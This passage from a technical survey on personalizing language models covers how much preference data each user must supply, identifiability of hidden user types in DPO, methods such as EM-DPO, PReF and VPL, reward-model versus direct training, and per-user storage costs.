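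Writing abstracts is a particularly odd test because the model gets little more than a title and must invent the findings. One paper in Jin and colleagues' experiment reviews methods of assigning orientations to image features and proposes two more. The OPPU adapter's abstract for that paper described a made-up technique called PCK and claimed it was highly accurate. GPT-5, the judge, gave this abstract 8 out of 10 for quality.

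GPT-5 judged only five abstracts per method. GAP-DPO averaged 8.4 out of 10 for alignment with the real abstract, compared with 6.0 for OPPU and 6.6 for the task-adapted model. Much of that gap comes from one paper on personality and product ratings, for which both supervised models wrote about software. Without that paper, the averages are 8.5, 7.3 and 8.0, in the same order.

These benchmarks measure how well a model imitates a person, not how well it gives that person what they want. Someone who writes rambling reviews may prefer to read short ones, and may want an assistant that writes better than they do. Neither ROUGE scores nor a judge that compares the output with the user's own text can measure this difference. DITTO's study of 16 email writers at least used texts that people had edited until they were satisfied with them. Overlap with past writing remains a standard measure, and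 *Less Is Personal* (September 2026) scores LaMP's writing tasks with ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L.

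## How much data must each user supply?

Benchmarks for personal adapters tend to use people with long histories, but most chatbot users provide much less data. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors vote for the better of two models' answers. According to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), the site's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) found that only 115 of 13,383 users in an earlier dataset from the same site had cast at least 25 votes.

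### How many choices reveal one taste

As with FSPO's examples, N choices between two responses can distinguish at most 2^N users. If the 1,500 personas that Singh and colleagues invented all answered the same eight questions, about six would share each set of answers on average. Distinguishing all 1,500 would take at least 11 choices.

Real choices provide less information than this limit allows. A choice provides a full bit only if both responses were equally likely to be picked. If 90% of people would pick the same response, a user's choice provides only 0.47 bits on average.

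People are also inconsistent. Suppose a system only has to find out whether a user prefers short or long answers, and it goes by the majority of the user's choices. The table shows how many choices it needs to be right about 95% of the time.

| How often the user's choices follow the taste | Number of choices |
|---|---|
| 60% | About 65 |
| 70% | 15 |
| 80% | 7 |
| 90% | 3 |

Halving the distance between a user's consistency and 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. *PRISM-X* gives some evidence of how consistent real people are. Kirk and colleagues had participants both rate and rank the four models they had just talked to. The ratings and rankings agreed on the best model 68.8% of the time and put roughly four in five pairs of models in the same order. Participants made both judgements about the same conversations in the same sitting, so their choices about different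 topics in different weeks are probably less consistent.

Most people also have more than one taste that matters. If someone follows each of three tastes 70% of the time, 15 choices per taste, or 45 in total, leave a 14% chance of getting at least one taste wrong. Lowering that chance to 5% takes 27 choices per taste, or 81 in total.

Even this assumes that the two responses in each pair differ in only one respect. If one response is short and formal and the other is long and chatty, a user who picks the first may like brevity, formality or both. If the shorter response is also the more formal one in every pair, collecting more choices won't separate the two preferences.

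### What one choice per person cannot show

Having many users does not always make up for having little data on each one. A developer could use the pooled data to work out which types of user exist, then match each new person to a type. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) prove that this can fail even with infinitely many users if each one makes only a single choice between two responses.

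They assume that a user's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, such as its length or formality, and that the weights differ between users. In their counterexample, half the users have one set of weights and the other half have the same weights with opposite signs. If the first half choose response A over response B with probability p, the second half do so with probability 1 − p, so the population splits 50/50 on every pair. A population in which everybody picks at random would produce the same data.

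A third option separates the two populations. Suppose half the users give a long answer a reward of 3, a medium one 0 and a short one −3, while the other half have the opposite rewards. Any two of the three answers still split the vote evenly. But when users choose their favourite of all three, the results look like this:

| Population | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half want long, half want short | 47.6% | 4.7% | 47.6% |
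| Nobody has a preference | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Hardly anyone in the divided population likes the medium answer best, but comparing answers two at a time can't reveal this. Users only need to pick their favourite of the three answers, not rank them all.

The general result, from a 2012 econometrics paper by Jeremy Fox and colleagues, is that one choice from each of infinitely many users determines the whole distribution of weights, if each choice is among at least three options and a few other conditions hold. The distribution can't have extremely heavy tails, the responses must vary enough in every feature, and the options people see must not depend on their tastes. PRISM offered enough options, but its participants wrote their own opening messages, which were probably related to their tastes.

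Chidambaram and colleagues claim in their abstract that choices between two responses are insufficient with "finite user data", but they prove this only for one choice per user. In their counterexample, two choices per user would be enough. If users follow their taste 80% of the time and each compares a long and a short answer twice, they make the same choice both times in 68% of cases, compared with 50% if they have no preference. This agrees with Shirali and colleagues' result that a corrected DPO loss needs two labels from the same person. The practical lesson is either to offer three options or to record which choices came from the same person.

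Chidambaram and colleagues also point out that enough varied choices between two responses identify one user's weights without data from other users. But this takes at least as many choices as there are features, which means thousands if the features are a language model's internal activations.

The positive result also has a limit, since we can know the distribution of tastes in a population without knowing any one person's taste. A single choice among three options still provides at most 1.6 bits about the person who made it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers the more basic question of whether disagreement in such data reflects lasting differences between people or comes from people with no preference who had to pick something.

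### DPO with hidden types

To find the types in practice, Chidambaram and colleagues combine DPO with expectation-maximization, a standard method for sorting data into groups when nobody has labelled the groups. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, trains one policy for each of K types:

1. The program makes K copies of the reference policy and assumes that all types are equally common. It uses a simple clustering method for a first guess at who belongs where, because identical copies would otherwise stay identical.
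2. For each user and each type, it multiplies together the probabilities that the type's policy gives to the user's recorded choices, then multiplies the result by the type's current share of the population. Rescaling the K results to add up to 1 gives the probability that the user belongs to each type.
3. It sets each type's share to the average of these probabilities over all users.
4. It trains each type's policy with the DPO loss on everybody's choices, weighting each choice by the probability that the person who made it belongs to that type.
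5. It goes back to step 2.

Suppose there are two equally common types of user, and the first type's policy gives a user's choice a probability of 0.7 while the second's gives it 0.4. After that choice, the probability that the user belongs to the first type is 64%. Three such choices raise it to 84%, and eight raise it to 99%. With only one choice per user, step 2 leaves most users split across several types, so each policy trains on a mixture of different types' preferences.

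Chidambaram and colleagues tested the case from their theorem by simulating users who each had one of three personalities. Two were exact opposites, each held by 30% of users, and the third was unrelated to them. Each user picked the phrase that suited them best from two or three options. The table shows how often the best-fitting policy predicted the choices of users with each personality.

| Training | First opposite type (%) | Second opposite type (%) | Unrelated type (%) |
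|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with every user's type known | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |

Adding a third option helped the two opposite types, as the theory predicts, but only by three to seven points. It made EM-DPO slightly worse for the third type, where ordinary DPO beat both versions. Chidambaram and colleagues say the three-option version performed best overall, which is a generous reading of these numbers. Knowing everyone's type helped much more than the third option did, so identifiability with infinitely many users doesn't seem to help a developer much with a finite number.

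The other test of EM-DPO gave each user 32 choices. It simulated 1,500 people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, who answered survey questions with the same probabilities as real respondents in their country. EM-DPO predicted 73.5% of choices on average across the four countries, compared with 73.0% for ordinary DPO and 74.0% for separate policies trained with the country known. It also gave larger margins to the chosen answers than ordinary DPO in all four countries. But knowing the country added only one point of accuracy, probably because the four countries' answers overlap too much, so this dataset is a weak test of how well EM-DPO finds types.

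### Fewer personal numbers, fewer choices

Sharing more of the model across users leaves less to learn about each one. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, do this for reward models. Their method, PReF, gives user i the reward

$$r_i(x,y)=\lambda_i^1\,\phi^1(x,y)+\lambda_i^2\,\phi^2(x,y)+\dots+\lambda_i^J\,\phi^J(x,y)$$

One network, trained on many users' choices, outputs the J base reward functions φ. Only the J weights λ are specific to each user, much like the short list of cluster weights in P-DPO. Fitting these weights to a new user's choices is an ordinary logistic regression. With 40 choices per user, using more than about six base functions brought little improvement.

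PReF needed about 25 times less data from each user to match the performance of a separate reward model for that user. Shenfeld and colleagues tested reward models with half a billion parameters, using labels from language models that played the users, so the result doesn't measure how much data a personal policy needs. The baseline is also weak, because a separate model for each user learns nothing from other users' data, and few people would train half a billion parameters on a few dozen choices.

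Variational Preference Learning (VPL), by Poddar and colleagues, is a more informative comparison because it also learns from many users and turns a new user's choices into a vector. A language model judged each method's responses against those of the unpersonalized model. With five choices per user, PReF won 77% of the comparisons and VPL won 78%. With ten choices, they won 83% and 80%, and with 20, they won 85% and 80%. PReF's particular structure therefore gives it an advantage of a few points over another method that shares structure across users.

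The simulated users in that test each had two traits, taken from different pairs in a list of seven opposites such as verbose or concise. This makes 84 possible users. Five choices can separate at most 32 of them, while seven could in principle separate all 84. This may be why PReF gained six points between five and ten choices but only two between ten and 20. Real people's preferences aren't limited to these 84 combinations, so there's no reason to expect the gains to shrink at the same point for them.

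*P-GenRM* (2026), another work on reward models, reports an even earlier plateau. Accuracy on a dataset based on Chatbot Arena rose from 59.8% with one choice per user to 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, then was 72.5% with four. The paper explains the plateau by saying that three is the smallest number of choices that can show whether a preference is consistent. But three choices allow only eight sets of answers, and if a user follows their preference 70% of the time, the majority of three choices matches it only 78% of the time. The plateau more likely reflects a limit of this model or dataset than how much there is to learn about a person.

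PReF also reduces the number of answers each user must give by choosing which questions to ask. After each answer, it estimates how uncertain each direction in the space of weights still is, then generates two responses that differ as much as possible in the most uncertain direction. If earlier answers have established how much a user cares about length, the next pair might contrast formal and casual wording. With these questions, 15 answers did as well as more than 40 answers to random questions. A policy method such as FSPO could choose its examples the same way.

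PReF needs less data from new users because it learns its base functions from earlier ones. That earlier data is hard to collect, since several people must judge the same pair of responses. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, so no two people judged the same pair. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had language models add about 50 simulated judgements for each prompt.

### What the theory guarantees

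Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, analyse this kind of sharing mathematically. They assume that a shared function compresses d features of a response into k numbers, with k much smaller than d, and that each user's reward is a weighted sum of those k numbers. There are N users, who each make n choices. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall in user i's expected reward, compared with a target policy, is at most a constant times

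$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,S}{N\,n}+\frac{k+\log(N/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here S measures how complicated the whole reward model is, and the formula leaves out a small regularization term. The first fraction is the error from learning the shared function, which all N·n choices help to reduce. The second is the error from learning the user's own weights, which depends only on n apart from a slowly growing logarithm.

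If the shared function is linear, S grows with dk + Nk, the number of parameters in the shared function plus k weights per user. Without sharing, each user needs their own d weights, for a total of Nd. With 4,096 features (d), six weights per user (k) and 1,500 users (N), there are about 33,600 parameters to learn with sharing, or 22 per user, and more than six million without it. The constants in the bound are unknown, so these counts can't be converted into numbers of choices, but they show why separate models need far more data.

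Park and colleagues also prove that, for some problems of this kind, every algorithm falls short by at least a constant times √(k/n), no matter how many other users contribute. So other people's data can teach the model which tastes exist, but they can't replace the user's own choices. Because of the square root, halving the remaining error takes four times as many of those choices.

The guarantee requires users to be diverse, meaning that their weights spread fairly evenly over all k dimensions. If nobody in the training data cares whether answers are funny, the shared function never learns to measure humour, so a new user's k weights can't represent a preference for it. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026), whose subtitle describes user diversity as necessary and sufficient, studies a similar model in which users choose from two or more responses. Park and colleagues prove that, if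 users are diverse, nearly the same bound holds for a new user whose weights are fitted with the shared function frozen.

Users can also be grouped into K clusters, with one policy for each. More clusters make the people in each one more alike but leave less data for each policy, so the best K depends on how much data there is.

None of this applies directly to DPO, because Park and colleagues learn explicit rewards, then choose a policy that does well under the most pessimistic reward consistent with the data. They also need the training responses to resemble those the target policy would write. The general pattern should hold for a policy with user embeddings, but the formula is only a guide because a neural network's response to an embedding isn't a weighted sum.

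### Studies with real people

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 choices set the user's weights. The other 15 were between a GPT-4o answer and a version adjusted to those weights. Volunteers preferred the adjusted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). That is a good result for 15 choices and base functions learned entirely from simulated users. But like FSPO's human study, this one did not include a pooled model for comparison.

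*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) is unusual in varying the amount of data with real people. Its method, UserAlign, asks the user for comparisons and then picks from a fixed pool of outputs, without training a policy. The pool had 20 text responses per question about food, or 40 images per question in a visual task. Participants made five or ten comparisons in the food task and 10 or 20 in the visual task, and the paper reports that the improvements over simpler methods on simulated users carried over to humans. Even with perfectly reliable answers, it takes at least five comparisons to single out one of 20 responses and six to single out one of 40 images, so these budgets leave only a little room for inconsistency.

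*FaST* (2025) trains on each user's answers to a short questionnaire. But its evaluation relies heavily on language models as judges, and it leaves a study with real users to future work.

People seem willing to supply this kind of data. Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM participants how acceptable they found different ways of personalizing a model. Methods based on participants' explicit judgements or stated preferences averaged 74 out of 100, while methods that infer preferences without asking, for example from chat history or psychological traits, averaged 53.

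The table lists how much data the main policy methods used from each person.

| Method | Data from each user | Who the users were |
|---|---|---|
| P-DPO, summaries | About 2,300 choices | Real annotators with **synthetic** labels |
| P-DPO, six opposite instructions | 8,239 to 9,356 choices | **Synthetic** |
| P-DPO, PRISM | About 46 ratings | Real |
| FSPO, main tests | 4 or 8 choices | **Synthetic** |
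| FSPO, human study | 9 choices | Real |
| NP-DPO | Up to 6 choices during training | **Synthetic** |
| PPT | Up to 15 choices | **Synthetic** |
| EM-DPO, personality phrases | 1 choice | **Synthetic** |
| EM-DPO, opinion surveys | 32 choices | **Synthetic**, based on real surveys |
| DITTO | Fewer than 10 texts | Real |
| OPPU | The user's past texts | Real, with the longest histories |

The figures for synthetic users are probably too optimistic for real ones, who are likely to choose less consistently. The FSPO personas' labels were about as predictable as those of someone who follows a preference 97% of the time. One choice from such a persona is a better guide to a single preference than 15 choices from someone who follows it 70% of the time.

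## Does it work better than a reward model followed by reinforcement learning?

In theory, both methods produce the same policy. Suppose a user chooses response A over response B 80% of the time, and the reference policy gives the two equal probability. A reward model that takes the user into account gives A a reward log 4, or about 1.39, higher than B's. Reinforcement learning with β = 0.5 then produces a policy that outputs A 16 times as often as B. DPO with the same β learns the same gap between its implicit rewards, so its policy has the same 16-to-1 odds.

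This requires unlimited choices from the user and a model flexible enough to fit them. Both routes must also use the same reference policy, the same β and the Bradley–Terry loss. IPO, the loss that gave FSPO its best results, has a target margin of 0.3 in this example instead of 1.39, which gives odds of less than 2 to 1. When a study compares a reward model with an IPO-trained policy, the loss may therefore explain part of the difference.

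Real users supply far fewer choices, and the two routes then learn from different things.

### Fresh samples, unrated prompts and reuse

Suppose a user has compared ten pairs of answers about cooking and always picked the shorter one. During training, the policy starts writing some answers as bare lists of ingredients. No recorded answer looks like that, so the DPO loss doesn't measure whether the user would like such lists, and their probability changes only as a side effect of updates on other answers. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the lists that the policy generates, and the next update uses those scores.

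That helps if the scores are right. If the reward model has learned only that this user likes short answers, it will give the lists high scores and the policy will write more of them. Reinforcement learning searches for responses with high scores, so it is good at finding a reward model's mistakes. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still learn the wrong preference from the data. P-DPO's empty summaries came from labels that always favoured the shorter text, and a reward model trained on those labels would also give an empty summary the highest score.

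A reward model also lets a developer train on prompts that nobody has rated. With 40 ratings from one person, the developer can have the policy answer 10,000 other prompts and score every answer with that person's reward model. Direct training can use only the recorded pairs. This difference matters more for personalization than for pooled training, because dividing a dataset among its users leaves little data for each one. However, the 10,000 scores are all extrapolated from the same 40 ratings, so they apply the existing estimate of the person's preferences to more situations without adding new information about the person.

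Singh and colleagues had GPT-4o choose on behalf of the invented users in FSPO's training data, in effect using it as a reward model before training began. The policy couldn't search for weaknesses in GPT-4o's judgement during training, but it could still learn any errors in the labels.

A reward model is also easier to reuse. It can score text from any model, so a developer who replaces the base model can train the new policy against the old reward model. The developer can also reuse recorded preference pairs by running DPO again on the new base model. In both cases, the training data are responses from older models, which may look less and less like what the new one writes. P-DPO's user embeddings, however, work only with the model they were trained with, so the developer has to learn them again. A separate reward model's user vectors stay valid, and only the policy needs retraining.

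A reward model can personalize a system without any change to the policy. Li and colleagues suggest having a shared policy write N responses and showing the user the one with the highest personal reward, which is called best-of-N sampling. With 16 responses, there is an 81% chance that at least one is among the best tenth of what the policy would write for that user. However, every answer then takes 16 responses' worth of computation, and the reward model has to score a good one highest. A DPO-trained policy can also rank candidates by their implicit rewards, but that takes a pass through both the policy and the reference policy for each candidate.

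### How variational preference learning works

Variational preference learning (VPL) takes the reward-model route but, like NP-DPO, turns a new user's choices into a vector. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, start from the idea that each user has hidden characteristics z that affect their rewards. Nobody observes z, so an encoder estimates it from the user's choices. One training step for a language reward model goes like this:

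1. The program picks a user and draws several of that user's labelled pairs, D (eight in most of the language tests).
2. A frozen language model turns each response into a list of numbers. The encoder combines these into a mean and a variance for every entry of z.
3. The program draws z at random from the normal distribution with that mean and variance.
4. The reward model scores both responses in another pair from the same user, with z as an extra input.
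5. The program updates the encoder and the reward model to reduce the loss.

The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|D)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the usual reward-model loss for this user. In the penalty, q(z|D) is the encoder's distribution for the user, and p(z) is a single distribution meant to cover the whole population. The weight λ determines how strongly training pulls the two together.

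The program then trains a policy that also receives z. It repeatedly draws a z from p(z), which amounts to inventing a user, and trains the policy to earn a high reward from that user. This lets the policy be trained on many more users than the dataset contains. A real user then labels a few pairs, the encoder estimates their z, and the policy uses it to respond without further training.

Estimating a distribution instead of a single vector lets the system measure, from the variance, how uncertain it still is about the user. Poddar and colleagues used the variance to choose questions whose answers would reveal the most about z. In their simulations, policies did as well with these questions as with twice as many random ones.

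However, they trained policies only in simulated control tasks. In one, users wanted an agent to go to different places in a maze. In another, 100 users each had their own ranking of five places in a home where a robot could leave a bowl. Policies trained with pooled reward models chose one place for everybody or went to the wrong one. VPL's policies did much better, and in the maze they did nearly as well as a policy that was given each user's goal. The maze and robot-arm policies learned from a fixed set of recorded movements, using offline reinforcement learning. These experiments therefore didn't test one of the main advantages of reinforcement learning, which is that the policy can get feedback on its own new attempts.

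In their language experiments, Poddar and colleagues trained reward models but no policies. They used UltraFeedback, the dataset from which Kobalczyk and colleagues made their helpful and honest users, and simulated two or four types of user in the same way. The table shows how often each reward model gave the higher reward to the response the user preferred.

| Reward model | Two types, GPT-2 (%) | Four types, GPT-2 (%) | Two types, Llama 2 7B (%) |
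|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 49.8 | 53.5 | 47.2 |
| VPL | 74.8 | 61.5 | 76.4 |

With two types, the dataset again contained only pairs on which the types disagree, which keeps the pooled models near 50%. The four types agree on many pairs, and a few examples often aren't enough to identify a user's type. This probably explains much of VPL's lower score with four types. When all the labels came from the type that values honesty, VPL scored 77.2% and an ordinary reward model 77.0%, so VPL's extra components didn't lower its score when all users had the same preferences.

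VPL also beat the pooled models when Poddar and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels that the encoder received. When they reversed half, the labels carried no information and VPL performed like a pooled reward model.

In the UltraFeedback runs, the weight λ was zero, so nothing kept the encoder's vectors close to p(z). This matters for training a language policy, because a z drawn from p(z) may not represent a user like those the reward model was trained on. A developer could instead draw z from the encoder's estimates for real users, but would lose some of the benefit of inventing new ones.

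### When users' rewards have different scales

A reward model that distinguishes between users creates a problem for reinforcement learning that a pooled one doesn't. Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards had very different scales for different values of z. They give the example of two responses whose rewards could be 100 and 50 or 50 and 0, since both pairs imply the same choice. Strictly, this example shows that adding a constant to the rewards doesn't affect the choices. The scale becomes arbitrary when a user's choices are perfectly consistent, because the loss then keeps falling as the gap between the rewards grows.

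The scale of a user's rewards determines how strongly their preferences affect the policy. With β = 1 and two responses that start out equally likely, a reward gap of 1 gives odds of 2.7 to 1 for the preferred response, and a gap of 4 gives odds of 55 to 1. Two users with equally firm tastes could therefore get quite different policies because training scaled up one user's rewards more than the other's.

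VPL's solution, VPL-SPO, replaces each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer the response to others in a sample, so the new reward always lies between 0 and 1. It is a Borda score for one user, like the one pooled training produces for a whole population. In a maze test, it worked better than dividing everyone's rewards by the highest reward, and better than dividing each user's rewards by their average, which failed badly.

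Scale also affects who has the most influence on a shared policy. Reinforcement learning programs often normalize rewards by subtracting an average and dividing by the standard deviation. Responses with a positive result become more probable and those with a negative result become less so. Suppose a batch contains nine users from the majority, whose rewards for two responses are 8 and 4, and one from a minority, whose rewards are 2 and 1. This is what happens to them:

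| Normalization | Majority's preferred response | Majority's other response | Minority's preferred response | Minority's other response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 1.05 | −0.66 | −1.52 | −1.95 |
| Each user separately | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

When the program normalizes all users' rewards together, it pushes down both of the minority user's responses, including the one they like, and barely distinguishes between them. Two reinforcement learning methods from 2026, P-GRPO and PARPO, address this by normalizing rewards per group or per user, so that the majority doesn't dominate.

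A drawback of separate normalization is that the program treats a slight preference, or noise in the reward model, as a strong preference. A user who hardly cares, with rewards of 5.1 and 5.0, also gets 1 and −1.

DPO is less affected by differences in reward scale between users. A pair's influence on a training step depends on how wrong the policy's current ranking is, and that influence has an upper limit, so users with larger rewards don't get more influence. The majority can still dominate by supplying more pairs. FSPO addresses this by sampling a user before sampling pairs, which gives someone with 20 choices as much weight as someone with 2,000. In theory, DPO still produces a sharper policy for a user whose choices are more consistent, as reinforcement learning would. IPO limits this by setting a finite target, much as VPL-SPO does by keeping rewards between 0 and 1.

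### Is FSPO's lead over VPL real?

Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on Roleplay. VPL, which uses a reward model, won 67.3% of comparisons against the original Llama model, while FSPO, which doesn't, won 82.6%. GPT-4o judged both using the same personas.

It isn't clear what the large gap of 15.3 points measures. VPL appears only in the results table, not among the five baselines that Singh and colleagues name when they describe the experiment. They don't give the size of its reward model, the number of labelled pairs it received, or the algorithm that turned its rewards into responses. Poddar and colleagues had never trained a language policy with VPL, so Singh and colleagues must have designed that step themselves. They list learning rates for supervised training and IPO and five values of β, but no settings for VPL. The missing settings matter because a baseline with default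 settings often loses to a method that its inventors have tuned on the task.

The other scores in the same table also suggest that something went wrong. Pooled IPO, which had no information about the user, beat VPL by 5.1 points. In Poddar and colleagues' tests, VPL matched a pooled reward model when its information about the user was useless. A VPL policy that does worse than pooled training probably either lost something in the step from rewards to responses or started with a weaker reward model. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning against a good personal reward model would lose to FSPO.

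VPL also did better in Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, where it came close to PReF. The users, models and judge were different, but the result suggests that VPL's score depends heavily on who implements it.

FSPO also keeps the user's choices as text, while VPL compresses them into a vector. An experiment that isolated the effect of using a separate reward model would give the same representation of the user to both a reward model and a directly trained policy. Two papers come closer to that design.

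### One encoder, with and without a reward model

Kobalczyk and colleagues built a reward model, NP-BTL, with the same kind of encoder as NP-DPO. It uses the user's vector to score responses rather than to adjust a policy.

With only ten preference pairs, NP-BTL nearly matched the reward models that Kobalczyk and colleagues had trained separately for users who value helpfulness and users who value honesty. They describe similar results for NP-DPO's implicit reward. The results were also similar when they added a third type of user who values truthfulness.

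Accuracy is a fair way to compare how well the two methods score existing text, but any difference would partly reflect model size. NP-BTL scores responses using vectors from a frozen eight-billion-parameter Llama model, while NP-DPO trains a two-billion-parameter Gemma. NP-BTL was also used only to score responses, and nobody in this experiment trained a policy against it.

NP-BTL is much easier to train than NP-DPO. Its small networks work from vectors computed once, so each batch could cover 64 users, with up to ten example pairs and 20 pairs to predict for each. Memory limits reduced NP-DPO to one user at a time, with up to six example pairs and about eight to predict. Seeing many users helps a method learn how they differ, and doing so with a reward model takes far fewer computing resources.

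This may be why Kobalczyk and colleagues ran their more demanding tests only on NP-BTL. One test simulated users whose preferences were a random blend of helpfulness and honesty. Accuracy rose with more examples across all blends, so the reward model did more than sort users into two groups.

Another test varied how often the two types disagree. Only pairs on which they disagree help to identify a user's type. If the types are equally common, users always choose according to their type, and the types disagree on a share c of pairs, then after n random pairs the best possible guess about a user's type is wrong with probability (1 − c)ⁿ/2. Kobalczyk and colleagues proved a version of this for one pair, and the formula extends to n independent pairs.

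| Pairs on which the types disagree | Wrong after 1 pair | Wrong after 4 pairs | Wrong after 8 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 12.5% | 0.2% | Less than 0.01% |
| 50% | 25% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 37.5% | 15.8% | 5.0% |

With one example pair and artificial data, NP-BTL came close to these limits, but its errors increased when the two types agreed more often in the training data. On UltraFeedback, a model trained on data with 50% disagreement did clearly worse than those trained with 75% or 100%. The limits in the table apply to any method, including NP-DPO, because they come from the information in the user's choices. How well NP-DPO would learn from data with little disagreement is unknown. NP-DPO may need more such data than NP-BTL, since it trains on fewer users at once and has to learn to write.

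### One user model, with and without a reward model

The experiment on ten annotators' real choices, from the earlier version of Li and colleagues' paper, is a closer match. Li and colleagues also trained a personalized reward model on those choices, starting from the same GPT-J and using the same kind of user embeddings as P-DPO. The reward model's loss is the P-DPO loss with an explicit reward in place of the implicit one.

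| Training | Known annotators (%) | Unseen annotators (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 60.27 | 59.20 |
| Personalized reward model, e_0 + o_i | 61.72 | 60.65 |
| Personalized reward model, five clusters | 59.66 | 59.90 |
| Ordinary DPO | 60.48 | 60.99 |
| P-DPO, e_0 + o_i | 61.33 | 61.97 |
| P-DPO, five clusters | 60.98 | 61.27 |

For known annotators, the best personalized reward model is 0.4 points ahead of the best P-DPO policy, a difference within sampling error. For unseen annotators, P-DPO is ahead by 1.3 points. But ordinary DPO beats the pooled reward model by 1.8 points on the same annotators, so personalization does not explain P-DPO's lead. The reward models were also trained with a learning rate five times higher than the P-DPO policies.

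Personalization raised the reward model's accuracy by 1.45 points both for known annotators and for unseen ones, who had no personal embedding. The gain, like P-DPO's, therefore doesn't seem to come from knowledge of individuals. If neither approach learned much about the users, this experiment can't show which is better at personalization.

P-DPO's 61.33% is the score of the policy that would answer users, whereas the reward model's 61.72% is the score of a model that would still be needed to train one. After reinforcement learning, that policy might capture users' preferences as well as the reward model does, better or worse. Li and colleagues left training a policy against their reward model, and comparing it with P-DPO, to future work.

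PPT beat Personalized Soups in a comparison of final policies on Lau and colleagues' toy problem. But Personalized Soups was designed to combine known preferences, not discover them, so the result has more to do with learning from the conversation than with reinforcement learning.

### What pooled training suggests

Researchers have compared DPO and reinforcement learning more thoroughly for pooled preferences. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on Reddit summaries against proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. In 2024, however, Shusheng Xu and colleagues found that carefully tuned PPO models beat DPO on both dialogue and programming tasks. They also found that DPO performs worse when the recorded responses differ from what the model being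 trained would write.

This last finding probably carries over to personalization, and may matter more there. Each user has few recorded pairs, and the answers in them often come from many models, as in PRISM. A policy trained on those pairs learns which of other models' answers a person liked, and must generalize from those to its own.

PPO's advantage on programming tasks is less likely to carry over to personal preferences. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, so reinforcement learning can rely on the reward. Only the user can really judge what suits their taste. A reward model for pooled preferences learns a single reward function from thousands of choices or more, but a personal one trained on a few dozen of the user's choices will be wrong fairly often. Those errors matter more the better reinforcement learning is at maximizing the reward.

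### Conditions that favour each route

Direct training suits a developer who has one model to personalize and a record of users' choices between responses like those the model writes. It avoids the sampling loop, needs no separate reward model in memory, and works with modest resources. Singh and colleagues ran each experiment on eight GPUs for eight hours. Direct training is also safer if each user has provided too little data to train a reward model that stays reliable when a policy is optimized against it, as long as the policy shares most of what it learns across users.

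The reward-model route makes more sense when there are many unrated prompts but few labels, or when the base model changes often. It is also useful when the developer can't change the base model's weights, for example because another company provides the model through an online service. A personal reward model can still choose among the base model's responses.

A developer can also combine a personal reward model with DPO. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. This gives the policy feedback on its own writing and on prompts the user hasn't rated, without reinforcement learning, but the policy may again learn the reward model's mistakes. GAP-DPO works roughly like this, except that it scores responses by their overlap with the user's own text, which is available only for prompts the user has answered.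 Poddar and colleagues expect VPL's approach to work with methods that skip the reward model, as NP-DPO does.

The studies with real people don't settle which route users would prefer. PReF's win rate of 67% and FSPO's of 68.2% aren't directly comparable, because PReF was tested against GPT-4o, the model it was adjusting, while FSPO was tested against a three-billion-parameter model. In *PRISM-X*, none of the four models used a personal reward model.

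A study that tested the two routes directly would have to be fairly large. If people preferred one route's answers 55% of the time, it would need about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 52%, it would need about 4,900. A difference that small is plausible, given how little the learned embeddings added to ordinary DPO in *PRISM-X*.

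## What does it cost to store, serve and update a policy for every user?

To personalize a policy, a developer has to store something for each user, whether weights, vectors, a few numbers or the user's past choices. They also have to produce this data, apply it to each of the user's requests, and redo it when the user's tastes or the base model change. The storage and computation are easy to ignore in a typical experiment with a hundred or so test users, but with a million users, storage alone ranges from under 200 MB to more than 8 TB.

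### Storage for a million users

OPPU's private adapter for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 changes two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in each of the model's 32 layers. At rank 8, that makes 2 × 32 × 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 4,194,304 numbers, or 8.4 MB at the usual two bytes per number. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) gives the same size, 4.19 million parameters, for the OPPU adapters in its experiments. The P-DPO rows below assume ten vectors, as in Li and colleagues' main experiment, and a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries.

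| Kept for each user | Numbers per user | One million users | Shared parts, stored once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full copy of a seven-billion-parameter model | 7 billion | 14,000 TB | None |
| Private adapter (OPPU) | 4,194,304 | 8.4 TB | A 13 MB task adapter |
| Ten soft tokens (P-DPO, e_0 + o_i) | 40,960 | 82 GB | One adapter and e_0 |
| A vector (NP-DPO) | 256 | 512 MB | An encoder and one adapter |
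| Ten cluster weights (P-DPO) | 10 | 20 MB | One adapter and a 0.8 MB table |
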